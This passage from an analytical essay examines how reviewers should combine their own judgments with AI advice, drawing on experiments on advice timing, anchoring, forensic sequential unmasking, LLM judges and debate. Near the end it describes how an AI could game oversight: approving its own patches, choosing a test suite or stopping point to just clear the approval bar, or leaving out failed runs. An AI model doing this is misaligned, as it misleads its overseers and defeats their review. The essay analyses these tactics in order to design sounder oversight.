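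In the first experiment, 80 people could request the AI's answer by pressing a key, and did so on 26.5% of pairs. Compared with automatic advice, they made slightly more mistakes when the AI was right and perhaps fewer when it was wrong. They tended to follow the advice they had requested, right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could also request a similarity score. Those who requested the score then followed the AI less, which suggests they asked because they already doubted its answer.

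The third experiment is the closest to two-step advice. Its 86 participants answered first, and the software showed the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 44% of these disagreements, including 59% of those where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The final answers in their third experiment do not fit this conclusion well.

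| Wrong final answers, as a share of all pairs | Advice with the case | Advice after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI, which was wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Different answer from the AI, which was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

About two-thirds of the 2.8% were pairs on which the participant had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so the software showed no advice. If we count only the pairs on which people saw advice, the figure drops to 0.9% and over-reliance seems to have fallen by more than half. Whether agreeing with an unseen mistake counts as reliance is debatable, but the answer is wrong either way. If a company shows advice only after a disagreement, its reviewers may take the absence of advice as confirmation.

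### When asking first is worth it

Across these experiments, asking first tends to make people accept less wrong advice and less right advice, though the physicians seem to have escaped the second effect and the last face-matching experiment ran the other way. Where the trade exists, a company can work out which side of it matters more. Let

- a be the share of cases in which the AI is right,
- o be the reduction in over-reliance from asking first, among cases where the AI is wrong,
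- u be the increase in under-reliance, among cases where the AI is right,
- Cₒ and Cᵤ be the costs of one error of each kind.

Asking first is better if

(1 − a) · o · Cₒ > a · u · Cᵤ

If it also takes the reviewer longer, the left side has to exceed the right by at least the cost of that time.

The radiologists' results on undisputed findings give o = 4 points and u = 2 points. If both errors are equally bad, asking first is better when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. In the software example, merging a faulty patch loses 3 and rejecting a sound one loses 1, so the break-even accuracy rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

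| Cost of accepting wrong advice, relative to rejecting right advice | Ask first if the AI is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 20 | 98% |

The table only illustrates the calculation, since o and u come from a small experiment and would differ for other judges and tasks. Still, it shows why asking first becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI systems improve, unless their remaining mistakes are serious. Kokje and colleagues similarly recommend delayed advice for high-risk work such as passport control, and immediate advice where the stakes are low and time matters. They add that when an algorithm is far better than people, rejecting its correct answers is the bigger concern.

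The value of a should match the kind of advice the judge is looking at. The radiologists' AI was right on 94% of findings overall. About 99% of the findings it left unflagged were absent, but only 52% of those it flagged were present. If o and u were the same for both kinds of advice and the errors were equally serious, hiding the flags until the radiologist had answered would make sense, even though the tool's overall accuracy is far above the two-thirds threshold.

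### Whether following the AI is anchoring

Many researchers describe the influence of one-step advice as anchoring, in which an initial value shifts a later estimate toward it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so any influence it had was a mistake.

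In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) objects to the label because an AI's answer usually contains information. His main example is an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, showed them practice cases consistent with that figure, and then gave them advice that was right only about 60% of the time. Participants did worse than an unaided group when the advice was wrong, and the researchers took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that it is reasonable to follow a source you have been led to believe is 85% accurate. He adds that every condition that made people follow wrong advice less also made them follow right advice less. In his view, the more common problem is that people depart too far from the advice of an AI that performs better than they do.

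Collins is right about experiments that look only at cases where the AI is wrong. Anyone who follows a source that is right 85% of the time will be wrong the other 15%, and we can't tell from those errors alone whether the policy was sensible. Other designs can distinguish bias from sensible reliance.

The most direct way to test whether advice biases people's judgments is to use advice they know to be random, such as a number from a spun wheel. Any movement towards that advice is then a bias, although a company would still have to find out whether the same thing happens with useful advice.

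A second approach is to record the judge's belief before and after the advice, tell them how accurate the AI is, and compare the change in belief with the change Bayes' rule implies. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 such pairs of beliefs. Their 377 participants looked at photographs of faces, gave the probability that each person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and answered again. About half had information about the AI's accuracy.

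Suppose the AI's verdict is independent of the judge's own impression and right 80% of the time for both age groups. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "over 21" should then move a judge who sees a 50% chance that the person is over 21 to 80%, but a judge who starts at 5% to only about 17%. Participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. On average, they moved seven points towards the advice. So people may give an AI too much weight in one situation and too little in another. This Bayesian benchmark is only approximate because the AI and the participant judged the same photograph and could make the same mistake.

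A third approach keeps the evidence the same and varies how the judge receives it. The comparison between the radiologists who accepted 71% of flags and those who accepted 65% is a test of this kind. Both groups had seen the same evidence by the end, so at least one of them departed from the ideal. But the comparison does not show whether the first group relied too much on the flags or the second relied too much on their own first answers.

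The radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, so a flag that appeared at 60% gave them no extra information. But their estimated chance of reporting a finding jumped at that threshold, by 24 points with one-step advice and 11 points with two-step advice. The usual defence, that the advice is informative, does not explain this jump. The flag may have drawn their attention, since a red mark is easy to notice in a list of 33 items. If so, their mistake was neglecting the unflagged findings rather than trusting the flagged ones too much.

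In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the order in which people saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews. The 278 participants rated four products after reading the description and again after each source. On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The actual reviews moved people about equally in either position.

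This could be anchoring on the AI, or it could be that people who had already read some reviews had less to learn from a summary of them. Without a correct rating to compare against, we also can't tell whether people moved too far. It is more useful for oversight that people often misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their rating more. Recording a reviewer's judgment before they see the AI's advice is therefore more reliable than asking them afterwards whether it swayed them.

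### Whether the first answer changes the final one

Recording a provisional judgment may also make the judge examine the case properly, as the physicians' spoken thoughts suggest. But it may commit them to an answer they would otherwise have abandoned. The study of trainee teachers lists both effects among several explanations that its results cannot distinguish between.

The radiologists' 5% revision rate is weaker evidence of commitment to a first answer than it appears. The evidence appears strongest for findings that they reported and the AI had not flagged. The two-step group's final answers included roughly 750 of these. At most about 130 could have been present by the majority standard, because the AI missed so few findings, yet the radiologists withdrew only 18 unflagged findings when they saw that there was no flag. But the one-step group, who had no first answer to defend, reported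 unflagged findings nearly as often (7% of the time, compared with 8%), so most of this reluctance must have another cause, such as confidence in their own reading of an X-ray.

The face-matching participants were more confident when they kept a correct answer against the AI's wrong advice than when they correctly switched to the AI's answer. This may be because they were reluctant to back down, or just because the pairs people get wrong at first are harder.

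An experiment could isolate the effect of recording an answer by giving two groups the same time alone with each case before the advice appears, and asking only one group to record its answers. If people in that group then followed good advice less often than the other group, commitment to their first answers would be the likely reason. If both groups did equally well, and better than people who saw the advice immediately, the benefit would come from the time spent thinking, and a company could get it by delaying the advice for a minute.

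The effect probably also depends on whether the first answer matters to the judge. Kovach and colleagues made it matter by basing the bonus on a randomly chosen belief, which was equally likely to come from before or after the advice. A company that rates its reviewers could likewise choose at random which answer to rate.

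## Whether first judgments should be sealed, recorded or replaced

Once a reviewer has judged a case without seeing the AI's answer, the company has to decide what to do with that judgment. It can seal the verdict and count it as a vote alongside the AI's. It can record the verdict and let the reviewer change it later, logging any changes. Or it can ask for a written record of the evidence instead of a verdict, and have someone decide from that record without going back to the original material. Researchers have tested the first two policies mainly with people and the third with language models.

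### Sealed verdicts and a tie-breaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A human and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human judges the case, also without advice, and that answer is final. Nobody revises a judgment, and at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

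On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote of three that stops as soon as two votes match. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy. Let h be the chance that a human is right and m the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that all errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first human and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second human agrees with that one:

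accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

If humans are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826), more often than a human or the AI alone. The first human and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 people per case. A majority vote among three humans, also stopping when two agree, would need an average of 2.42 people and be right 78.4% of the time.

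The tree overrules the AI only when both humans would oppose it. In this example, both humans are right and the AI is wrong in 9.8% of cases, while both are wrong and the AI is right in 7.2%, so the tree is only 2.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. When two such humans agree, they are right about 84% of the time, so the tree does worse than the AI alone if the AI is more accurate than that.

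People tend to get the same cases wrong, so assuming that their errors are independent is optimistic. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models this overlap by assuming that the second human repeats the first one's answer in some share of cases and answers independently in the rest. The table shows the results when that share is 30% and the AI's errors are still independent of the humans' errors.

| | Independent humans | Humans who share errors |
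|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three humans | 78.4% | 74.1% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 78.8% |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Shared errors make the tree look better against an all-human panel and worse against the AI. The same pattern appears in Berger and colleagues' results on six real datasets, which cover skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasting. The tree beat a vote of three humans by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28–44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets.

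### How the tree compares with ordinary advice

Berger and colleagues compared sealing both verdicts with showing the reviewer the AI's answer. They used ten published datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting rearrest. The tree, which seals both verdicts, was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with an uncertainty interval of 3.7 to 5.3.

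The researchers also compared the tree with 16 versions of AI advice that came with some kind of explanation. The tree did better in 11 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. Those last three all involved versions of a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a tie-breaker was practically guessing and could not correct many mistakes.

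The gain comes from how the two arrangements settle disagreements. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the human's own answer and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. For comparison, the table adds a third policy of following the AI in every disagreement.

| Disagreements settled correctly | Advised person | Tie-breaker | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 34% | 71% | 100% |
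| When the AI is wrong | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| Overall | 52% | 62% | 62% |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from wrong advice but also meant they ignored much of the right advice. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to keep, did much better than advised people when the AI was right. They did much worse when it was wrong, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead tie-breakers too.

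On these averages, having a second person settle disagreements was no more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. The tree takes more labour, but it ensures that a human has independently reached each final answer, which matters where the law requires human responsibility. It also gives some protection against a bad AI. If the 80% AI in the earlier example were actually right only half the time, letting it decide every case would give 50% accuracy, while the tree would still give 70%.

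Advised people would not have had to improve much to match the tie-breakers. They would have needed to adopt correct opposing advice about half the time, instead of 34%, while still rejecting 80% of wrong advice. The shortfall in adoption may also be smaller than it looks. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers inferred adoption from the difference between the groups. Where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, the researchers set the adoption rate to zero, although there was no disagreement to settle. That lowers the 34% and raises the 80%. The 4.45-point gain is unaffected because it compares final answers directly.

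The more important reservation is that nobody used the tree to make these decisions. The researchers took answers that people had given without AI help, then combined them in every possible pairing. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed. They might take more care over the case, or guess which answer was the colleague's and side with it. A company could prevent this by hiding its tie-breaks among ordinary first reviews.

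Across the ten datasets, the tree needed between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, with an average of 1.34. So 100 cases take about 34 extra human judgments and yield about 4.5 fewer errors, or one error avoided for every eight extra judgments. Eight extra judgments are worth making to avoid a missed melanoma, but not to avoid a misread beer review. It is also unclear whether a tie-breaker is the best use of the extra labour, because the comparison gave the advised arrangement only one person per case.

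The tree's advantage over ordinary advice depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. For first judges of middling accuracy, the tree beat ordinary advice by 9.7 points when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of people, but lost by 3.3 points when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to rank people and to simulate the tree. Still, a company with one excellent reviewer should probably reserve that person for settling disagreements.

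### Who should hold the AI's vote

In all these datasets, the AI classified something it had not made. In oversight, the obvious AI to consult about a patch may be the one that wrote it, but giving that AI the vote would be a mistake. If it always votes to approve its own patches, the tree accepts any patch approved by the first reviewer or, if the first rejects it, by a second. If each reviewer independently lets through 30% of faulty patches, the tree would let through 51%, which is worse than using a single reviewer and no AI.

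A separate monitoring model should therefore cast the vote, preferably one that does not share the author's blind spots. Such a model usually gives a probability, and the company chooses the threshold at which it counts as a vote to reject. *The hybrid confirmation tree* points out that this choice controls which errors the whole procedure makes. At one extreme, the monitor votes to reject everything, so a patch needs approval from both humans. Only 9% of faulty patches get through in this example, but the procedure would also reject more of the sound patches. Thresholds between the extremes offer compromises that the company could not get from two humans alone.

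### Recorded verdicts in forensic science

Sealing a first judgment prevents the judge from correcting a mistake that later evidence would reveal. Forensic scientists have tried to allow such corrections while limiting how much the later evidence influences their view of the earlier evidence.

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, which may be smudged or incomplete, with a clear print from a known person. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a mark to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the first examiner noted seven points on the mark, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print. The examiners also began to see features in the mark that were not there. They were using Mayfield's print to interpret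 the evidence against him. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later emphasized working in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect, partly in response to this error.

The best-known version of that approach is linear sequential unmasking, which Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out with several colleagues. It has three main rules:

1. The examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence alone, documents what it shows and states how confident they are.
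2. The laboratory reveals the suspect's sample as late as possible, and only when the examiner needs it.
3. The examiner may then revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must document every change.

The procedure grew out of *Sequential Unmasking*, an earlier proposal for DNA work. Under that proposal, the analyst commits to what would count as a match by first writing down which genetic variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor. The laboratory then reveals reference samples one by one, starting with people whose DNA everyone expects to find, such as the victim. Before seeing any suspect's profile, it also calculates how common a matching profile would be in the population.

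The earlier proposal let analysts change their first interpretation as much as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes bias easier to see but does not remove it. They suggested that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or allow examiners to add features but not delete any. It could also let examiners freely revise observations they were initially unsure about, but forbid changes to confident ones or require a blind review by a second examiner.

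The confidence rule is easy to apply to software review. Before opening the AI's explanation, the reviewer lists the lines that worry them and how sure they are about each. If the explanation resolves a vague doubt about line 12, the reviewer can drop the doubt and note why. If the reviewer was certain that line 40 deletes customer records and the explanation changes their mind, someone who has not read the explanation checks line 40.

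A later, expanded version adds criteria for ordering the evidence. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it, experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For the patch, the code and independent test results would come before the AI's account of them.

### Evidence and objections

Good evidence shows that outside information can change forensic judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a confirmed alibi. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.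 But evidence of bias doesn't show that a particular order of work removes it. A laboratory can also keep a confession from the examiner entirely, whereas the examiner has to see the suspect's print.

Ulery and colleagues measured how often fingerprint examiners change their markup of a crime-scene print after seeing the known print. They gave 170 working examiners 22 pairs of prints each, and the software displayed the known print only after the examiner had marked up the crime-scene print. Examiners then added or deleted minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, in 90.3% of the comparisons they declared matches. In the study's only false match, the examiner made extreme changes and added almost all of the matching points after seeing the known print.

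A log of changes is therefore useful only if someone looks at their size and kind. An alarm for every change would flag nine in ten matches, nearly all of them correct. A rule that allowed additions but forbade deletions would have permitted most of the changes behind the one false match. That single error is also weak evidence for where a laboratory should set a limit.

Many of the changes were probably improvements. When examiners did not declare a match, they added features more often if the two prints came from the same source, which suggests that the known print can draw attention to genuine details. Ulery and colleagues note that some specialists prefer a reversible process, in which analysis and comparison repeat and overlap, to a strictly linear one. Everyone in the study followed the linear procedure, so we cannot learn from it which process produces fewer errors.

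The only direct test of sequencing among these sources had a discouraging result. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their preregistered experiment, in which 308 laypeople assessed a fictitious offender's risk of committing another crime using a scoring tool that combines specified facts about a case. Some participants received only those facts, while others also received irrelevant information, either before or after using the tool. The irrelevant information biased their final assessments equally whether it came before or after they used the tool.

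Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who defend the method, replied that it calls for excluding irrelevant information rather than delaying it. They also objected that the experimenters told participants the tool's correct score, which no expert would be told in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on what is relevant, and that the feedback gave all participants the same starting point. They agreed that other parts of the method, including documenting changes, still need testing.

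With the feedback, participants had a correct, unbiased score to start from, but they still let irrelevant information pull their final assessment away from it. So having a sound first judgment is not enough to protect the final one. Participants had no limit on how far they could depart from the score and no second person to question the departure. Those are the parts of linear sequential unmasking that might have helped.

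A more basic objection is that context makes decisions more accurate, so experts should have as much of it as possible. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this counterargument persistent and cites an analysis by Thompson against it. If irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker grounds, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

The objection would be stronger if the examiner made the final decision. In a trial, other people combine the examiner's report with the rest of the evidence, and they may count some of it twice. Suppose the odds of guilt start at even, a confession favours guilt by 4 to 1, and the print favours it by 10 to 1, independently of the confession. Together they justify odds of 40 to 1. If the examiner lets the confession influence the report and says the print favours guilt by 40 to 1, jurors who then add the confession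 arrive at 160 to 1. A manager can make the same mistake by reading the AI's explanation and then consulting a reviewer who was persuaded by it. If the reviewer recorded an estimate before seeing the explanation, the manager can use that estimate without counting the explanation twice.

### Whether reviewers get stuck on a recorded score

Recording a first judgment would do harm if people then revised it too little. Reviewers at scientific conferences, for example, score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then change the score, but they seldom do. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine learning conference, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the replies. Reviewers may have been anchored to their first opinion, as authors often complain, or the replies may have been weak.

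In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) separated these explanations with a randomised trial. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review a paper the team had invented, about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products online. Its main result appeared in an animated figure. Half the participants saw the animation, in which a rating rose from 2.21 to 2.63. The others saw only the first frame, which showed a rise to just 2.23. After this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise.

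By then both groups had seen the same paper, so without anchoring their scores should have matched on average. Reviewers also had no reason to keep penalising the authors for the fault, because nobody had caused it.

| Average score | First score, frozen figure | Revised score | Score from those who saw the animation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

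The revised scores did not differ reliably from the comparison group's on either measure. For the quality of the evaluation, which the figure directly affected, the reviewers' revisions removed the whole difference between the groups.

Of the 54 people who could revise, 39 left their overall score unchanged. The comparison group shows that the better figure made a difference of only about half a point to the overall score, but someone who saw only a log of the revisions would probably have called these 39 people stubborn. A low rate of revision is therefore weak evidence of anchoring.

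The trial does not rule out anchoring, however. The final gap in overall scores was 0.13 points, but the scores varied so much that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, a range that includes a gap as large as the original one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants, since scores varied more than they had planned for. Among the 13 least confident people in each group, revised scores were about half a point below those of the comparison group, but with groups this small the difference may be due to chance.

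The setting also made it unusually easy for reviewers to change their minds. The correction was clear, it arrived within the same half-hour meeting, and no colleagues were watching. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the social side of a real conference, where reviewers may defend a position because others have seen it. At work, reviewers could therefore still resist changing a judgment because they want to look consistent. The trial gives companies some reassurance that people who write down a first judgment can still revise it, as long as the new evidence is clear and revising carries no penalty.

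### Replacing the evidence with a record of it

Besides recording the verdict, a company could ask for a written list of the relevant evidence, freeze it, and base the decision on it alone. Auditors would then know exactly which evidence the decision was based on.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested this with two AI judges from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model chose the better of two answers to a question, and Singh compared its choices with preferences that people had already expressed. The test used 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets. Each model judged every pair under each of four protocols, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments.

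- **Standard:** the model reads the question and both answers, explains its reasoning and chooses.
- **Structured:** the model does the same, but must also set out its criteria and quote evidence from both answers.
- **Evidence lock:** the model reads everything and writes down the evidence without naming a winner. In a separate call, with no memory of the first, it sees only that record and chooses.
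- **Pointwise lock:** the model assesses each answer in a separate call, and a third call chooses from the two written assessments.

The table shows how often each model agreed with the human preference, and how often its choice changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Protocol | Agreement, Claude | Agreement, GPT-5 | Changed with order, Claude | Changed with order, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
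| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% |

The evidence lock reduced agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5 compared with the structured protocol. Both protocols require the model to write down evidence, so that step cannot explain the drop. The evidence lock also did worse than standard judging with both models on all three datasets. Claude wrote more than twice as much text under the evidence lock as under the structured protocol.

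Human preferences are an imperfect standard, and a judge might agree with them less because it ignores superficial qualities that people like. But the evidence lock also roughly doubled how often the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. Such choices are inconsistent by any standard, because order has no bearing on which answer is better.

The most likely cause is that the record leaves things out. In a secondary analysis of Claude's explanations, another model checked whether they mentioned the consideration that decided the human raters' judgment. They mentioned it 73% of the time under the standard protocol and 65% under the evidence lock. The second call cannot repair an omission because it no longer has the original answers. But the evidence lock also adds a call, freezes the record, and separates gathering evidence from choosing, and Singh acknowledges that the experiment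 cannot isolate which of the four changes lowered agreement. A fifth protocol could help by giving the second call both the frozen record and the original answers. If agreement recovered, the cause would be the removal of the originals.

This result does not count against sealing a verdict. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the first human's verdict is final, but the tie-breaker sees the whole case. In linear sequential unmasking, the first analysis stays on file, and the examiner can still go back to the crime-scene mark. Neither procedure takes evidence away from the person deciding. The evidence lock does, and it doesn't fix any verdict. An ideal judge could never gain from having the original answers replaced with a summary, because the judge could write the same summary from those answers.

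The judges in Singh's experiment were also models, and the second call received only the record. A human reviewer who decides from notes taken that morning still remembers some of the code. The closer human parallel is a handover, in which a manager approves a patch after reading only the reviewer's summary, or an automatic monitor escalates a suspicious case with a short description. The loss may be larger or smaller with people, and a company could measure it by giving some managers the summary alone and others the summary with the patch.

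Until someone has done so, it seems sensible to follow Singh's advice and send the original material along with the record, and to let the second reader correct the record where it is incomplete. If the company also wants an independent opinion from the second reader, that reader should judge the patch before opening the first reader's notes.

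## When the later evidence is an argument made by an AI

An AI explaining a patch chooses which facts to include, how to arrange them and when to stop, so its explanation can depend on what it stands to gain, unlike the result of an independent test. An explanation in which every sentence is true may still tell the reviewer little if the AI could have written an equally convincing one about a faulty patch. Whether reviewers should lock their judgments before reading the explanation depends on how much they can learn from evidence chosen by an interested party.

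### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an interested party can gain just by choosing what evidence to gather. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor and judge both start out believing there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose.

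With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. An investigation that revealed the truth would make her right every time, but would convict only 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
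| Investigation points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Investigation points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She is assumed to convict, and a very slightly more accurate investigation would give her a reason to. She therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. She is right about those 30 and all 40 she acquits, so she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as with no evidence.

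The judge has updated correctly throughout. Her estimates average 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as an ideal judge's must. The evidence has not hurt her, but it has no value for her decision. Her probabilities do improve, because she is now certain about 40 of the defendants, and her expected Brier score falls from 0.42 to 0.30. Chosen evidence can therefore improve a judge's Brier score without making her verdicts more accurate.

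Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that part of this pattern holds generally. If the persuader has designed the evidence optimally, a judge who takes the action the persuader likes least is always certain that it is right, and a judge who remains uncertain is indifferent between two actions. A reviewer facing such a persuader could rely on every rejection, but the evidence would only barely justify each approval the reviewer gave while uncertain.

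An AI that chose its own test suite could do the same to the reviewer who starts at 70% and needs 75% to approve. The suite most likely to win approval would pass every sound patch and seven in nine faulty ones. About 93% of patches would pass, and each pass would raise the reviewer's estimate to exactly 75%, where approving is worth nothing on average. The company's own test suite in the earlier example was worth 0.36 per patch.

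All this assumes that the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. If she took every result at face value, the prosecutor could design an investigation that always pointed to guilt, and she would convict everyone and be right 30% of the time. Locking the verdict before the investigation would therefore leave an informed judge's accuracy unchanged and raise a credulous judge's by 40 percentage points.

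She could also lock the standard instead of the verdict. Suppose she announces that she will convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 90%, and the prosecutor believes her. The prosecutor's best investigation now points to guilt for only one in 21 innocent defendants. She convicts about 33 defendants in 100, of whom 30 are guilty, and is right about 97% of the time. The standard is hard to keep, because when a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty, she would be right more often if she convicted.

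### Who decides when the evidence ends

Choosing when to stop collecting evidence can be as powerful as choosing the design. Suppose the evidence arrives in many small, honest pieces, and the prosecutor keeps collecting until the judge's estimate either reaches 50% or falls to zero. Because the final estimates must average 30%, the estimate reaches 50% in 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. The prosecutor gets the same conviction rate as before without hiding or slanting any piece.

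*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses this problem for a drug company that pays for trials and profits from approval, and a regulator that decides whether to approve. It starts from Wald's model, in which one person both pays for the evidence and makes the decision, and splits those roles between the company and the regulator.

If the company decides when to stop researching and then makes a single request for approval, it stops as soon as the evidence is just strong enough for the regulator to agree. When research is almost free and delay does little harm, the outcome approaches the prosecutor's, and the regulator rejects no good drugs but approves too many harmful ones. If the regulator can instead commit to a standard in advance, and research is free, the company reveals everything and the regulator makes no errors.

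A regulator that can always ask for more evidence, but cannot commit to a standard, demands more evidence than one that can commit. The company then gives up sooner when early results are poor, so both sides do better if the regulator fixes a more lenient standard in advance.

Research costs and delay largely reverse the ranking between a committed regulator and a company that decides when to stop trials. The regulator does not pay for the trials or share the company's profit, so it may demand so much evidence that the company abandons drugs that further trials would have shown to be good. Letting the company decide when to stop can then be better for the two together.

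This reversal applies only partly to AI oversight. Henry and Ottaviani count the drug company's profit as a benefit, but a software company has no reason to count an AI's reward for getting its patch approved. The software company also pays for the AI's testing, bears the delay and suffers from any faults. It is therefore close to Wald's single judge, who should decide when testing ends.

An AI agent often tests its own work and submits it when the results look good enough, so the agent decides when testing stops. A company can take back that decision by fixing the tests in advance or by letting the reviewer order more tests. The company also needs to see every result. In the drug model all results are public, so an agent that can leave out its failed runs has more power than the drug company in that model.

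A preset rule could keep either side from choosing when to stop. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, ended discussions among three, five or seven AI agents once their answers were concentrated enough. With three agents and four possible answers, that meant unanimity. But agents may agree because they share a mistake. On a set of contract questions, GPT-5-mini was right 83.4% of the time alone and 80.6% of the time in three-agent discussions that ended when a majority agreed.

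### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Both methods run in rounds, so the number of rounds determines when the judgment locks.

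In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let judges choose that moment. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. The experts had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the experts were humans, some from a university debating team, who stood in for future AI systems. The rest were copies of GPT-4.

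The judge gave a probability for each answer before the first round and after every round, then either continued or locked the current estimate. The score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50% and stops at once gets −1. The rule is strictly proper, and the penalty for continuing is small. A judge who is rightly 90% confident expects −0.47, and one who is rightly 92% confident expects −0.40, so another round is worthwhile if it typically adds two points of confidence.

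| Setting | Accuracy | Average rounds | Information per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

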